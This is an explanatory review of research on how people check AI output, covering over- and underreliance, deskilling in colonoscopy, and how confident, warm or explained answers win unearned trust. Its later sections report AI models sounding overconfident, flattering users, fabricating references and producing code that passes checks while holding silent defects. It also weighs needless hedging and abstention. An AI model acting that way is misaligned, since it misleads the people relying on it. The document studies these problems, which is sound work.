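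The effect on decisions is even less clear. Recruiters' accuracy in the experiment was 72.3% without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one, which Collins (2024) describes in *Human-AI collaboration* as "about the same". The one-point gap between the two AIs could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Collins quotes a popular account of the experiment from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, in which recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none, but recruiters with the better AI actually did slightly better than those with none.

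Dell'Acqua's claim that the weaker AI led to better decisions depends mainly on another measure, which combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The difference on that measure had borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

Collins also noticed that the 85% AI would have been more accurate without the recruiters, who lowered accuracy from 85% to 74%. Inattention alone can't explain the drop, since a recruiter who accepted every recommendation would have scored 85%. The recruiters rejected about 26 of every 100 recommendations, but only about 15 were wrong, so they overrode at least 11 correct ones. They also rejected 15% of recommendations from the AI that was almost always right, and practically all of those rejections were mistakes. On this task, underreliance reduced the recruiters' accuracy more than overreliance did.

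The instructions differed in wording as well as percentages. They described the 85% AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the 75% AI as performing "well" with "some mistakes". Collins suspects that the percentages themselves had no effect. If the wording mattered, a firm could perhaps keep people alert by describing a good AI more cautiously. The recruiters tried the AI in eight practice rounds with feedback, but the weaker AI would have made about two errors in those rounds and the better one about one, which is hardly enough to tell them apart. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would appear in a repeat of the experiment, but he is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

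In Dell'Acqua's mathematical model, recruiters' accuracy falls and then rises as the AI improves, much as at the firm that missed more errors for a time but eventually fewer. Recruiters examine an application themselves only if the AI leaves them in enough doubt to justify the effort. They examine everything if the AI is useless and don't need to examine anything if it is perfect, so their decisions are correct in both cases. They miss errors when the AI is good enough to rely on but still sometimes wrong.

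### How long does a visible failure keep people alert?

If a run of successes makes people relax, an obvious failure should make them more careful again. Dissanayake and colleagues tested this in the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*. In it, 36 people completed six Python programming tasks with a coding agent (an AI that writes and edits code by itself). The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a message described the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the check but contained a silent defect. The instructions had warned participants that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

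Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). They fixed 12 of 24 when the defect came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference was statistically significant both before and after adjustment for task difficulty.

This fits the idea that one success is enough to restore people's trust, but Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive because the 11 cases came from only six people. The drop to 9% is another reason for caution. Participants caught about 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure, so their success rate should have returned to about that level if the effect of the failure had simply worn off. Chance or unusually unobservant participants may explain some of the drop. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure (40%) than before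 one.

The experiment also shows that people can check and still miss errors. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the required check, such as running the code again or asking the agent to review it. But in 23 tasks these extra checks were too general to target any particular risk. For example, one silent defect made a billing program ignore refunds. A participant could have found it by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking that the balance was zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed it. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but failed to recognise it.

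After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They made extra checks about as often as before (in 91% of tasks, compared with 92%), so the improvement came from better checks. Practice may explain part of it, since everyone was more familiar with the work by then.

Every participant saw the same mixture of correct and faulty code, so the experiment can't show whether people would check less if the agent were more reliable. The clearest result in Dell'Acqua's experiment was the time people spent checking, but this experiment suggests that checking time is only a partial guide to how many errors people catch. Its participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time may have gone into fixing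 the code.

### Can surveys show whether people check less?

A single survey cannot show whether people check less as AI improves. In the *When Should I Trust This?* survey, nearly everyone said they checked at least sometimes, but this doesn't show whether they used to check more. Researchers would have to survey the same workers before and after their AI improved, and ask separately about important and trivial tasks. Several people interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they checked less when little was at stake or time was short. If the questions didn't separate the tasks, a worker who began using AI for trivial ones would report less checking even if her trust had not changed.

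People's reports of their own checking are also only partly accurate. In the programming experiment, participants rated how thoroughly they had examined the agent's work. Each participant tended to give higher ratings to tasks on which they had spent more time and run more tests. But participants who gave higher ratings overall were not measurably more thorough than those who gave lower ones. A survey that compares workers with each other may therefore reveal little about who checks more thoroughly, and asking the same worker repeatedly would be more informative.

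Confidence was an even worse guide. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 79% of the tasks in which they missed a silent defect. One interviewee said that, when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." If that is common, surveys will miss many of the most important lapses.

### How well supported is the claim?

There is good theoretical support and some direct experimental support for the claim that people check less as AI becomes more reliable. But there is very little support for the stronger claim that they check so much less that a better AI does as much harm as a worse one. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters made about the same number of correct decisions with an AI that was 85% accurate as with one that was 75% accurate, so the better AI's advantage disappeared. However, many of their mistakes came from overriding the AI when it was right, and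 their decisions improved by about ten points with an AI that was over 99% accurate.

His two imperfect AIs were also wrong in 25% and 15% of cases. The theories predict the greatest loss of attention at much lower error rates, such as 1% or 0.1%, where an experiment needs thousands of outputs to include even a few natural errors. The research on rare targets covers such low rates, but it uses images instead of AI output. Onnasch and colleagues' 18 experiments don't show how error rates affect attention, because they varied how much the machine did and not how often it was wrong.

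In a better test, similar groups of professionals would use AIs that do the same job and come with the same description but have different error rates, say 10%, 1% and 0.1%. After several weeks of ordinary use, researchers would plant the same errors in each group's work and count how many each group caught.

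## Does regular use of AI weaken the skill needed to check it?

Regular use of AI may weaken the skill needed to check it, but the evidence from working professionals is thin, and the best studies disagree. Losing the skill, which researchers call "deskilling", is a different problem from the falling attention described above, because someone who has lost it could read every line carefully and still miss an error. Researchers use the term "never-skilling" for trainees who rely on AI from the start and so never learn to do the work themselves.

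### The Polish colonoscopies

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can help by drawing a box around a suspicious area on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021, and from then on the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at these centres in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

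Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for an average of 27.6 years.

Both detection rates come from procedures done without AI. Rogelberg (2025), in *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse*, mistakenly gives 28.4% as the rate with AI. If that were true, the fall might show only that the AI had been useful. Romańczyk told Rogelberg that doctors may have become so used to looking for the box that they paid less attention without it, which he called the "Google Maps effect". This is speculation, because his team had not expected the result and had collected no data on its cause.

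The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. However, the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, so the adjustment may have missed other differences between the groups. According to Bauer's *The Institutional Window* (2026), other researchers have disputed in print that AI caused the fall, and a correction to the study has restored an omitted variable.

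The increase in colonoscopies is another possible explanation for the drop in adenoma detection, according to Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*. The study counted 795 colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and 1,382 afterwards (648 without AI and 734 with it), not including the first 100 at each centre after the introduction. Doctors who were that much busier might have found fewer adenomas even if they had never used AI.

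It is also unclear how much the fall mattered to patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy).

### A different result in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no deskilling. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. A polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma.

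| Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last, but the confidence interval for the experienced doctors does not rule out a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp.

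The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI before the final measurement, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have acquired a bad habit, such as waiting for the AI's box, without losing their ability. A habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of ability, but it would still affect patients for as long as the hospital used the AI.

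Other explanations could also reconcile the two results. The AI did not help the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so they may have paid it too little attention to become dependent on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of those seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. The Norwegian measure did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding them.

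Neither study directly measured how well doctors catch the AI's mistakes while using it. Their ability to find growths without help is a reasonable substitute measure, since they need that skill to notice a growth the AI has missed. But a doctor could find fewer growths alone and still be good at dismissing the AI's false alarms.

### Performance after the AI is taken away

Randomised experiments give clearer evidence about how people perform just after AI help ends, though not about professionals. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to solve a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar and the rest to work without AI. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could get the answer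 by typing one word. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone.

People with the chatbot did better while they had it, but worse than the others once it was gone.

| Final three problems | Solved: had AI | Solved: no AI | Skipped: had AI | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
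| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The differences in problems solved were 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations. The first is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak participant could pass that test by asking the chatbot. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before the chatbot was available, and the gap was 6 percentage points, compared with 17 in the first. The difference in skipped problems in the second experiment could have been due to chance.

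How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or clarification and 77% for those who had no AI. The groups had similar scores at the start, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated.

Each experiment lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for people to forget how to add fractions, so the results probably reflect reduced effort and missed practice more than lost skill. Participants were also paid the same whether or not their answers were right, so giving up didn't reduce their pay. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it grows with daily use.

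### People who never learned to do the work

Missed practice matters most to people who are still learning. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites research by Shen and Tamkin on programmers learning to use an unfamiliar software library. Those who relied on AI were hardly any faster on average, and were later worse at reading and debugging code by themselves, which are skills they would need to review code written by AI. The paper also cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students solved more problems with an AI tutor but, once it was taken away, scored below classmates who had never used it. A version of the tutor designed to support learning partly prevented this.

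Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling because there is no earlier performance to compare with. A hospital could test its senior radiologists before and after introducing AI. For trainees who had always used AI, it would have to compare their unaided work with that of earlier trainees at the same stage. The Norwegian trial doesn't test for never-skilling, since even its inexperienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

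Some newcomers may never get the chance to learn the skill. Bauer cites research that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline may have causes other than AI, but a firm that hires fewer juniors today will have fewer experienced reviewers in ten years, even if nobody's skills fade.

### Does a better AI require more practice?

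Singh and colleagues built a mathematical model of how a worker's skill changes. It covers workers who are less capable than the AI when it functions properly, and it uses four quantities:

- h is the share of the work in which the worker is actively involved.
- π is the probability that the AI fails.
- φ is the rate at which the worker learns.
- γ is the rate at which skill fades when the AI does the work alone.

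In the model, skill grows when the worker is involved and the AI sometimes fails, and it fades when the worker leaves the job to an AI that works. It stays constant when the gain equals the loss:

φ × π × h = γ × (1 − h)

(Both sides also depend on how often the AI works and how far the worker's skill is below the AI's, but these factors cancel.) The share of work needed to maintain skill is therefore

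h = γ / (φ × π + γ)

Bauer applies this formula to five occupations. For software development, Bauer sets π at 0.30, φ at 0.60 and γ at 0.55, which gives

h = 0.55 / (0.60 × 0.30 + 0.55) = 0.75

Developers would have to stay actively involved in three quarters of the work to keep their skill constant. If the AI improved until it failed only 3% of the time, the share would rise to 97%, because developers in the model learn only from failures and a better AI fails less often.

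Only the failure rate is based on measurement, and only loosely. Bauer takes it from studies that found security flaws in about 27% to 39% of AI-written code, which is different from the share of tasks the AI fails. The learning and erosion rates are assumptions. Bauer's evidence for rapid erosion in software is the decline in young people's employment, which doesn't measure forgetting. The 75% is therefore an illustration, not a target for a software firm.

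The claim that a better AI requires more practice also depends on the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. Bauer relaxes this assumption in an extended version of the formula. If people learn half as much from a correct case as from a failure, the share for software is 59% when the AI fails 30% of the time and 64% when it fails 3% of the time. If they learn equally from both, the share is 48% however reliable the AI is.

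Bauer believes that people learn little from checking correct output, and cites the mammography experiment in which wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists. But that experiment measured how radiologists responded to suggestions, not what they learned from checking them. A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's answer presumably gets the same practice whether or not the AI is right. It is more plausible that regular use of AI weakens the checking skills of people who only skim and approve its work.

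### Which skills can people afford to lose?

Some of the skills that AI replaces may be dispensable. Many people who use calculators have become slow at mental arithmetic, and few employers mind. In the model by Singh and colleagues, a firm whose workers can't move to a competitor has less reason to maintain their skills as the AI becomes more reliable, because the workers will seldom need to take over from it.

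A skill is safe to lose only if another dependable check can catch the errors it caught. A bookkeeper who can no longer add a column of figures will still discover a wrong total when the accounts don't match the bank statement. But if she forgets how to distinguish a repair from a purchase, and her software records a new delivery van as a repair, the accounts will still match the statement, and the mistake will go unnoticed unless someone else knows the difference.

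The other check must not have the same weakness. A second AI model may share the first one's errors, and a colleague who has relied on the same software for years may have forgotten the same rules.

Liu and colleagues object to applying the calculator comparison to learners, because people need basic skills such as fractions to acquire advanced ones such as algebra. An accountant who has forgotten how to do long division still understands what division means and can see that an answer is far too large, but a child who never learned long division may not.

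How quickly people could regain the skill also matters. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models a population that can come to depend on AI. In this model, how fast people relearn determines whether the population can return to working without AI, while how fast they forget affects how easily it becomes dependent. A firm takes a smaller risk with a skill that its staff could relearn in a week than with one that would take years of reading scans to relearn.

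In an emergency, there may be no time to relearn a skill. Rogelberg cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which ice disrupted the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew had not been effectively trained to fly manually in those conditions, and they followed faulty directions from another automated system.

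## Which features of AI output win unearned trust, and what can developers change?

People who lack the skill or time to check an answer often judge it by its style. They tend to trust an AI's answer more when it is fluent, confident, long, friendly or full of references, although none of these shows that it is right. Developers can change the style. They can also make a model state its doubts, decline some questions, explain its reasoning or show its sources, but experiments on these changes have had mixed results.

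### Why confidence means less from a machine

A tax adviser who tells a client "you can certainly deduct this" is risking their reputation. *How online misinformation works*, a 2025 paper on costly signalling, notes that confident statements persuade people more than hedged ones, but also do more to raise or damage the speaker's reputation. Advisers who are often certain and wrong will lose clients, so they have a reason to sound certain only when they have good grounds, and clients have some reason to believe them when they sound certain. The signal is imperfect because speakers sometimes overstate their confidence to get the effect they want, which is why listeners stay on their guard, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025).

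A language model risks nothing when it makes a claim. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, argues that developers train models towards what readers prefer, which produces fluent, assured prose whether or not the content is right. Mercier (2020) had argued that people are hard to deceive because they are good at judging who deserves their trust. Kubsch replies that people still have this ability, but that the signals it depends on no longer mean what they did when they came from a person with a reputation to lose.

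An AI company whose model was often confidently wrong would damage its reputation and lose customers. That gives it a reason to improve its answers on average, but it doesn't help a user work out which of today's answers to doubt. Journalists and experts can be held accountable for a claim afterwards, through correction, liability and loss of reputation, but there may be nobody to hold accountable when a machine gives a verdict. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) therefore proposes that, when the stakes are high, an AI should make a flat assertion only if it can present grounds that people can challenge, and should otherwise abstain.

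Technical vocabulary can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Kubsch imagines a student who asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. The right answer is that the ball loses some energy as heat and sound when it deforms against the floor. A wrong answer might cite the work-energy theorem and attribute the lower bounces to gravity slowing the ball on its way up. This sounds more scientific, but the ball regains all of that energy on the way down. Fabricated references can mislead readers in a similar way, because they look real until somebody looks them up. Kubsch cites a check that found 44.5% of references were fabricated in research proposals that a leading model had drafted without grounding them in the literature.

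People also expect AI to make mistakes the way humans do. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, observe that human errors cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing the answer. They argue that a language model's errors are spread more evenly, so it might fail at calculus or propose that cabbages eat goats, and sound equally sure of both answers. If they are right, a manager who checks the hardest part of an AI's report and finds it correct learns less about the easy parts than she would if a person had written it.

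A model's own calculations often contain a usable signal of which answers are doubtful, even though users see its errors come at "seemingly random times."

### What models know and what readers believe

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, but chatbots don't usually display these probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared them with readers' judgments. They showed people the models' answers with an ordinary explanation and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

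They then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Ability to tell right answers from wrong | Model's internal confidence | People reading its answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple-choice questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple-choice questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
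| GPT-4o, trivia questions | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Most of the model's information about which answers to doubt therefore never reached the reader. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

Longer explanations made this worse. In a second experiment, people believed answers most when they came with a long explanation, less with a short one, and least with none. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", a difference that could be due to chance.

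These models are old, and most of the participants had no expertise in the subjects. Steyvers and colleagues also chose questions that covered the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Experts who use a current model on routine questions would probably do better. But *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators noticed fewer errors as chatbots' answers became more plausible and fluent, so better writing might offset some of that advantage.

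### Warmth and agreement

*The Decision to Verify* tested whether a friendly manner affects people's judgment. Each of 199 participants answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. Some participants used a neutral chatbot, while the others received the same answers with emojis, emotional words and an opening that called the question "amazing". Participants could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

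A chatbot's warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.03). The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large but not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Warmth therefore seems to make people more likely to agree whether the answer is right or wrong, which does harm only when it is wrong. Warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked the answers.

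Whether people checked depended much more on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 never opened any. Those who trusted chatbots less were more likely to check. But opening more ordinary pages did not predict correct answers, perhaps because the experimenters had chosen questions on which online sources conflict.

The experiment may understate overreliance. To remove careless participants, the researchers excluded anyone who accepted all six answers and finished in under five minutes, but some of those people may have been the most trusting. The experiment also found underreliance. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much more likely to reject its answer, including when it was right.

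Agreement is a more troubling form of friendliness. A colleague's agreement is a good reason to be more confident if they reached the same conclusion independently from the evidence, but not if they agree with everyone. Kubsch cites research by Rathje and colleagues (2025) in which people preferred an agreeable model and trusted it more, even as short conversations with it hardened their views. A model that flatters its users would produce more escaped errors in which the AI confirms a wrong answer the person already had. People are also unlikely to look for these errors, since they often fail to check information that fits their beliefs.

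### Stating uncertainty

The simplest way to convey a model's uncertainty is to state it in the answer. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people believed answers most when they began with "I am sure", less when they began with "I am somewhat sure", and least when they began with "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's confidence in the answers was closer to the model's actual accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

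Participants' own answers, however, were no more accurate than the model's. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only people who can get a better one, for instance by looking it up, asking a colleague or postponing the decision.

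Developers could also have a model state its confidence as a percentage, but the percentages are often too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. A user who relied on those percentages would expect 12 errors in 100 answers and get 21. Stated confidence also changed less than accuracy did as questions became harder, which makes it an especially poor guide on hard questions.

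Asking a chatbot whether it is sure may not help much either. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate their confidence in each of four possible answers to a question. Only one answer could be right, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. Depending on the method, they averaged between 135% and 243% when the user had supposedly proposed the answer, and between 198% and 315% when the model had. A user might get a lower rating by presenting the model's answer as their own, but it would probably still be too high.

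A percentage can look more scientific than it is. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) warns developers not to present a model's confident wording as a calibrated probability unless they have tested it on the specific task and in the setting where people will use it.

Even accurate warnings lose their value if there are too many of them. Suppose a model gives an accountancy firm 1,000 answers, 50 of which are wrong. If it hedges every answer, the hedges won't help staff find the 50 errors. Staff will probably stop reading them, as operators do with alarms that are usually false.

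If the model instead hedges only its 100 least certain answers, and 30 of those are wrong, the staff can find 30 errors by checking 100 answers. They would have to check about 600 at random to find as many. But if they reject the hedged answers without checking them, they throw away 70 right answers to avoid 30 wrong ones, which is underreliance. The other 20 errors are also harder to catch, because they are among answers that sound certain, which the staff now have less reason to check.

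*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on what makes people question AI output. It found that general warnings, which apply to every answer alike, had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. More specific information looked more promising. People who read descriptions of where an AI tended to fail became better at spotting its errors in three kinds of task.

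### Declining to answer

A model can go further and decline to answer when it is too uncertain. If it withheld the 100 least certain answers in the accountancy example, the other 900 would contain only 20 errors. But the firm's staff would have to handle the 100 withheld cases, and the firm would make fewer mistakes overall only if they got fewer than 30 of those wrong. A qualified accountant might manage this, but the participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues probably would not have, since they did worse than the model when they overrode it.

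If an AI sometimes declines to answer, that can also change how people treat the answers it does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions. Some had an AI that advised them every time, while others had one that advised them only some of the time and told them it was selective. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the selective AI's advice, while those who did not tended to accept less of it.

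Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of comparing each recommendation with one's own judgment. Confident people who received advice on every decision accepted less of it as the experiment went on, although the advice was always sound. Getting no advice on some decisions seemed to give confident people a rest, but it left less confident people to face difficult decisions alone.

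The AI declined to give advice at random, not when it was uncertain, so the experiment doesn't show whether declining helps people avoid errors. The advice was also always sound, so accepting more of it could only help. If the AI were sometimes wrong, the same increase could lead confident users to accept more of its mistakes, especially if they believed it gave advice only when it was certain.

### When explanations help

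Research has often found that explanations do not remedy overreliance, even though a person who can see the reasons for an answer should be able to spot bad ones. Kubsch cites several papers, including one by Bansal and colleagues (2021), as evidence that measures of this kind can make people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

Explanations can win unearned trust partly because the model that produced the wrong answer also produces the explanation, which can be as fluent for a mistake as for a fact. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. In one experiment they reviewed, explanations led people to ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on incorrect answers. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people who had help checking factual claims were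 overconfident when they reached the wrong verdict, with average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) showed this with mazes, where people can weigh the effort of checking the AI's advice against the effort of solving the maze themselves. If an explanation draws the proposed route on the maze, people can check whether it crosses a wall.

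The same principle applies to office work. Suppose a bookkeeper's software classifies an invoice as a repair and explains that the supplier is a garage and garages carry out repairs. The explanation sounds reasonable but gives her nothing to check. If the software instead says that line 3 of the invoice describes a repair, she can look at line 3 and see that it reads "delivery van".

### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

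In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from images and short descriptions. Some had no AI advice. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

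| | Diagnosis only | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's (top) diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Wrong AI diagnoses followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

(The ranges in the bottom row depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.)

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed the AI's wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation (bottom row). This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that such reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors.

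Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. But this restriction excluded some of the cases in which GPT-4's help mattered most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The experiment is therefore better evidence that this format improves diagnoses than that it reduces overreliance.

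The ranked list did worst, even though doctors are used to considering several possible diagnoses. In three of the 20 cases, the right diagnosis was on the list but not at the top. Radiologists still followed most of the wrong top diagnoses, much as the raters in the research by Shi and colleagues rarely picked the right answer from a list of suggestions. The lists and the step-by-step explanations were about equally long, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. But the AI erred on different cases in each format, and those in the list format may have been harder.

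### Sources people can read

Sources can make an answer easier to check, because the reader can compare it with something the model didn't write. Blanchard and colleagues found that citing sources was among the more reliable ways to reduce reliance on wrong answers.

Few people open the sources, though. In *The Decision to Verify*, the chatbot's own links made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages people opened. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite an experiment in which links reduced overreliance even though people clicked on them only 22% to 28% of the time. They suggest the links may have worked partly because the sources, which the experimenters had chosen for their quality, looked credible. A chatbot that linked to unreliable pages might win the same trust without deserving it.

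Warren and colleagues therefore put the evidence next to the AI's answer. They gave 208 people eight claims to assess, each with an AI's verdict, the AI's level of certainty, and two documents they could click to open. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. For each claim, all participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used the documents less when they also had an explanation from the AI, and returned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. This is sensible if people can recognise a bad explanation, but if a wrong explanation is convincing, they may never open the document that contradicts it. Participants who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations and less on the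 documents.

An early trial of the experiment suggests that people will judge for themselves when they have the evidence and enough time. The first testers often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, so Warren and colleagues had to change the question and add a five-minute limit to make participants engage with its verdicts. The trial was small, but the time limit made the experiment more like ordinary work.

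To reduce overreliance, a developer could show the relevant source passage beside each claim and offer the AI's explanation only after the user has seen the passage. However, the passage won't show what the AI left out, such as a later judgment that overruled the one quoted.

### What developers ask of their models

AI companies now publish rules for how their models should behave, and some of these rules address unearned trust. Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, asks Claude to acknowledge its uncertainty when relevant and to avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". It also says Claude should not flatter users or tell them what they want to hear.

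Anthropic accepts that people can reasonably rely on sources they can't check, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia, as long as their trust responds to how reliable the source is. It describes acceptable forms of reliance as "those that a person would endorse on reflection". A manager who asks for code may only want it to work, while a trainee who types the same request may need to learn how to write it. The model can't tell them apart unless the conversation contains some clue.

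OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gives "Seek the truth together" as one of the Spec's main headings. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, lists "Express uncertainty" and "Don't be sycophantic" among the Spec's rules.

Neither company can satisfy its rules by having its model hedge every answer. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid "excessive warnings, disclaimers, or caveats" and answers that are vague out of needless caution. A model that follows Anthropic's constitution has to hedge its doubtful answers and state the others plainly, so it must be able to distinguish between them.

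The evidence suggests that models don't yet do this reliably. A nine-point gap between stated confidence and accuracy is hard to reconcile with a rule against conveying too much confidence. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude new constitution*, its January 2026 announcement of the document, that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to it. But the experiments on confidence asked models to rate how confident they were in their answers, whereas most users see only ordinary prose. A more direct test would have readers group a model's everyday answers by how certain they sound, then count how many in each group are right.

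Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* suggests that if people prefer confident answers, this training may teach models to sound more confident. It could encourage flattery in the same way. To counter overconfidence, developers could penalise confident mistakes more heavily than hedged ones during training. They would also have to penalise needless hedging, or the model could avoid the heavier penalty by hedging every answer.

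## When is it right to accept AI output without checking it?

It is right to accept AI output unchecked when there is good evidence that the AI is reliable on that kind of case, and when checking would add more mistakes than it removed or take more effort than its benefits justified. Experiments with planted errors make checking look more useful than it often is, because they focus on wrong outputs. At work, most outputs a reviewer sees are right, and reviewers sometimes replace right outputs with wrong answers.

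### Trusting what you cannot check

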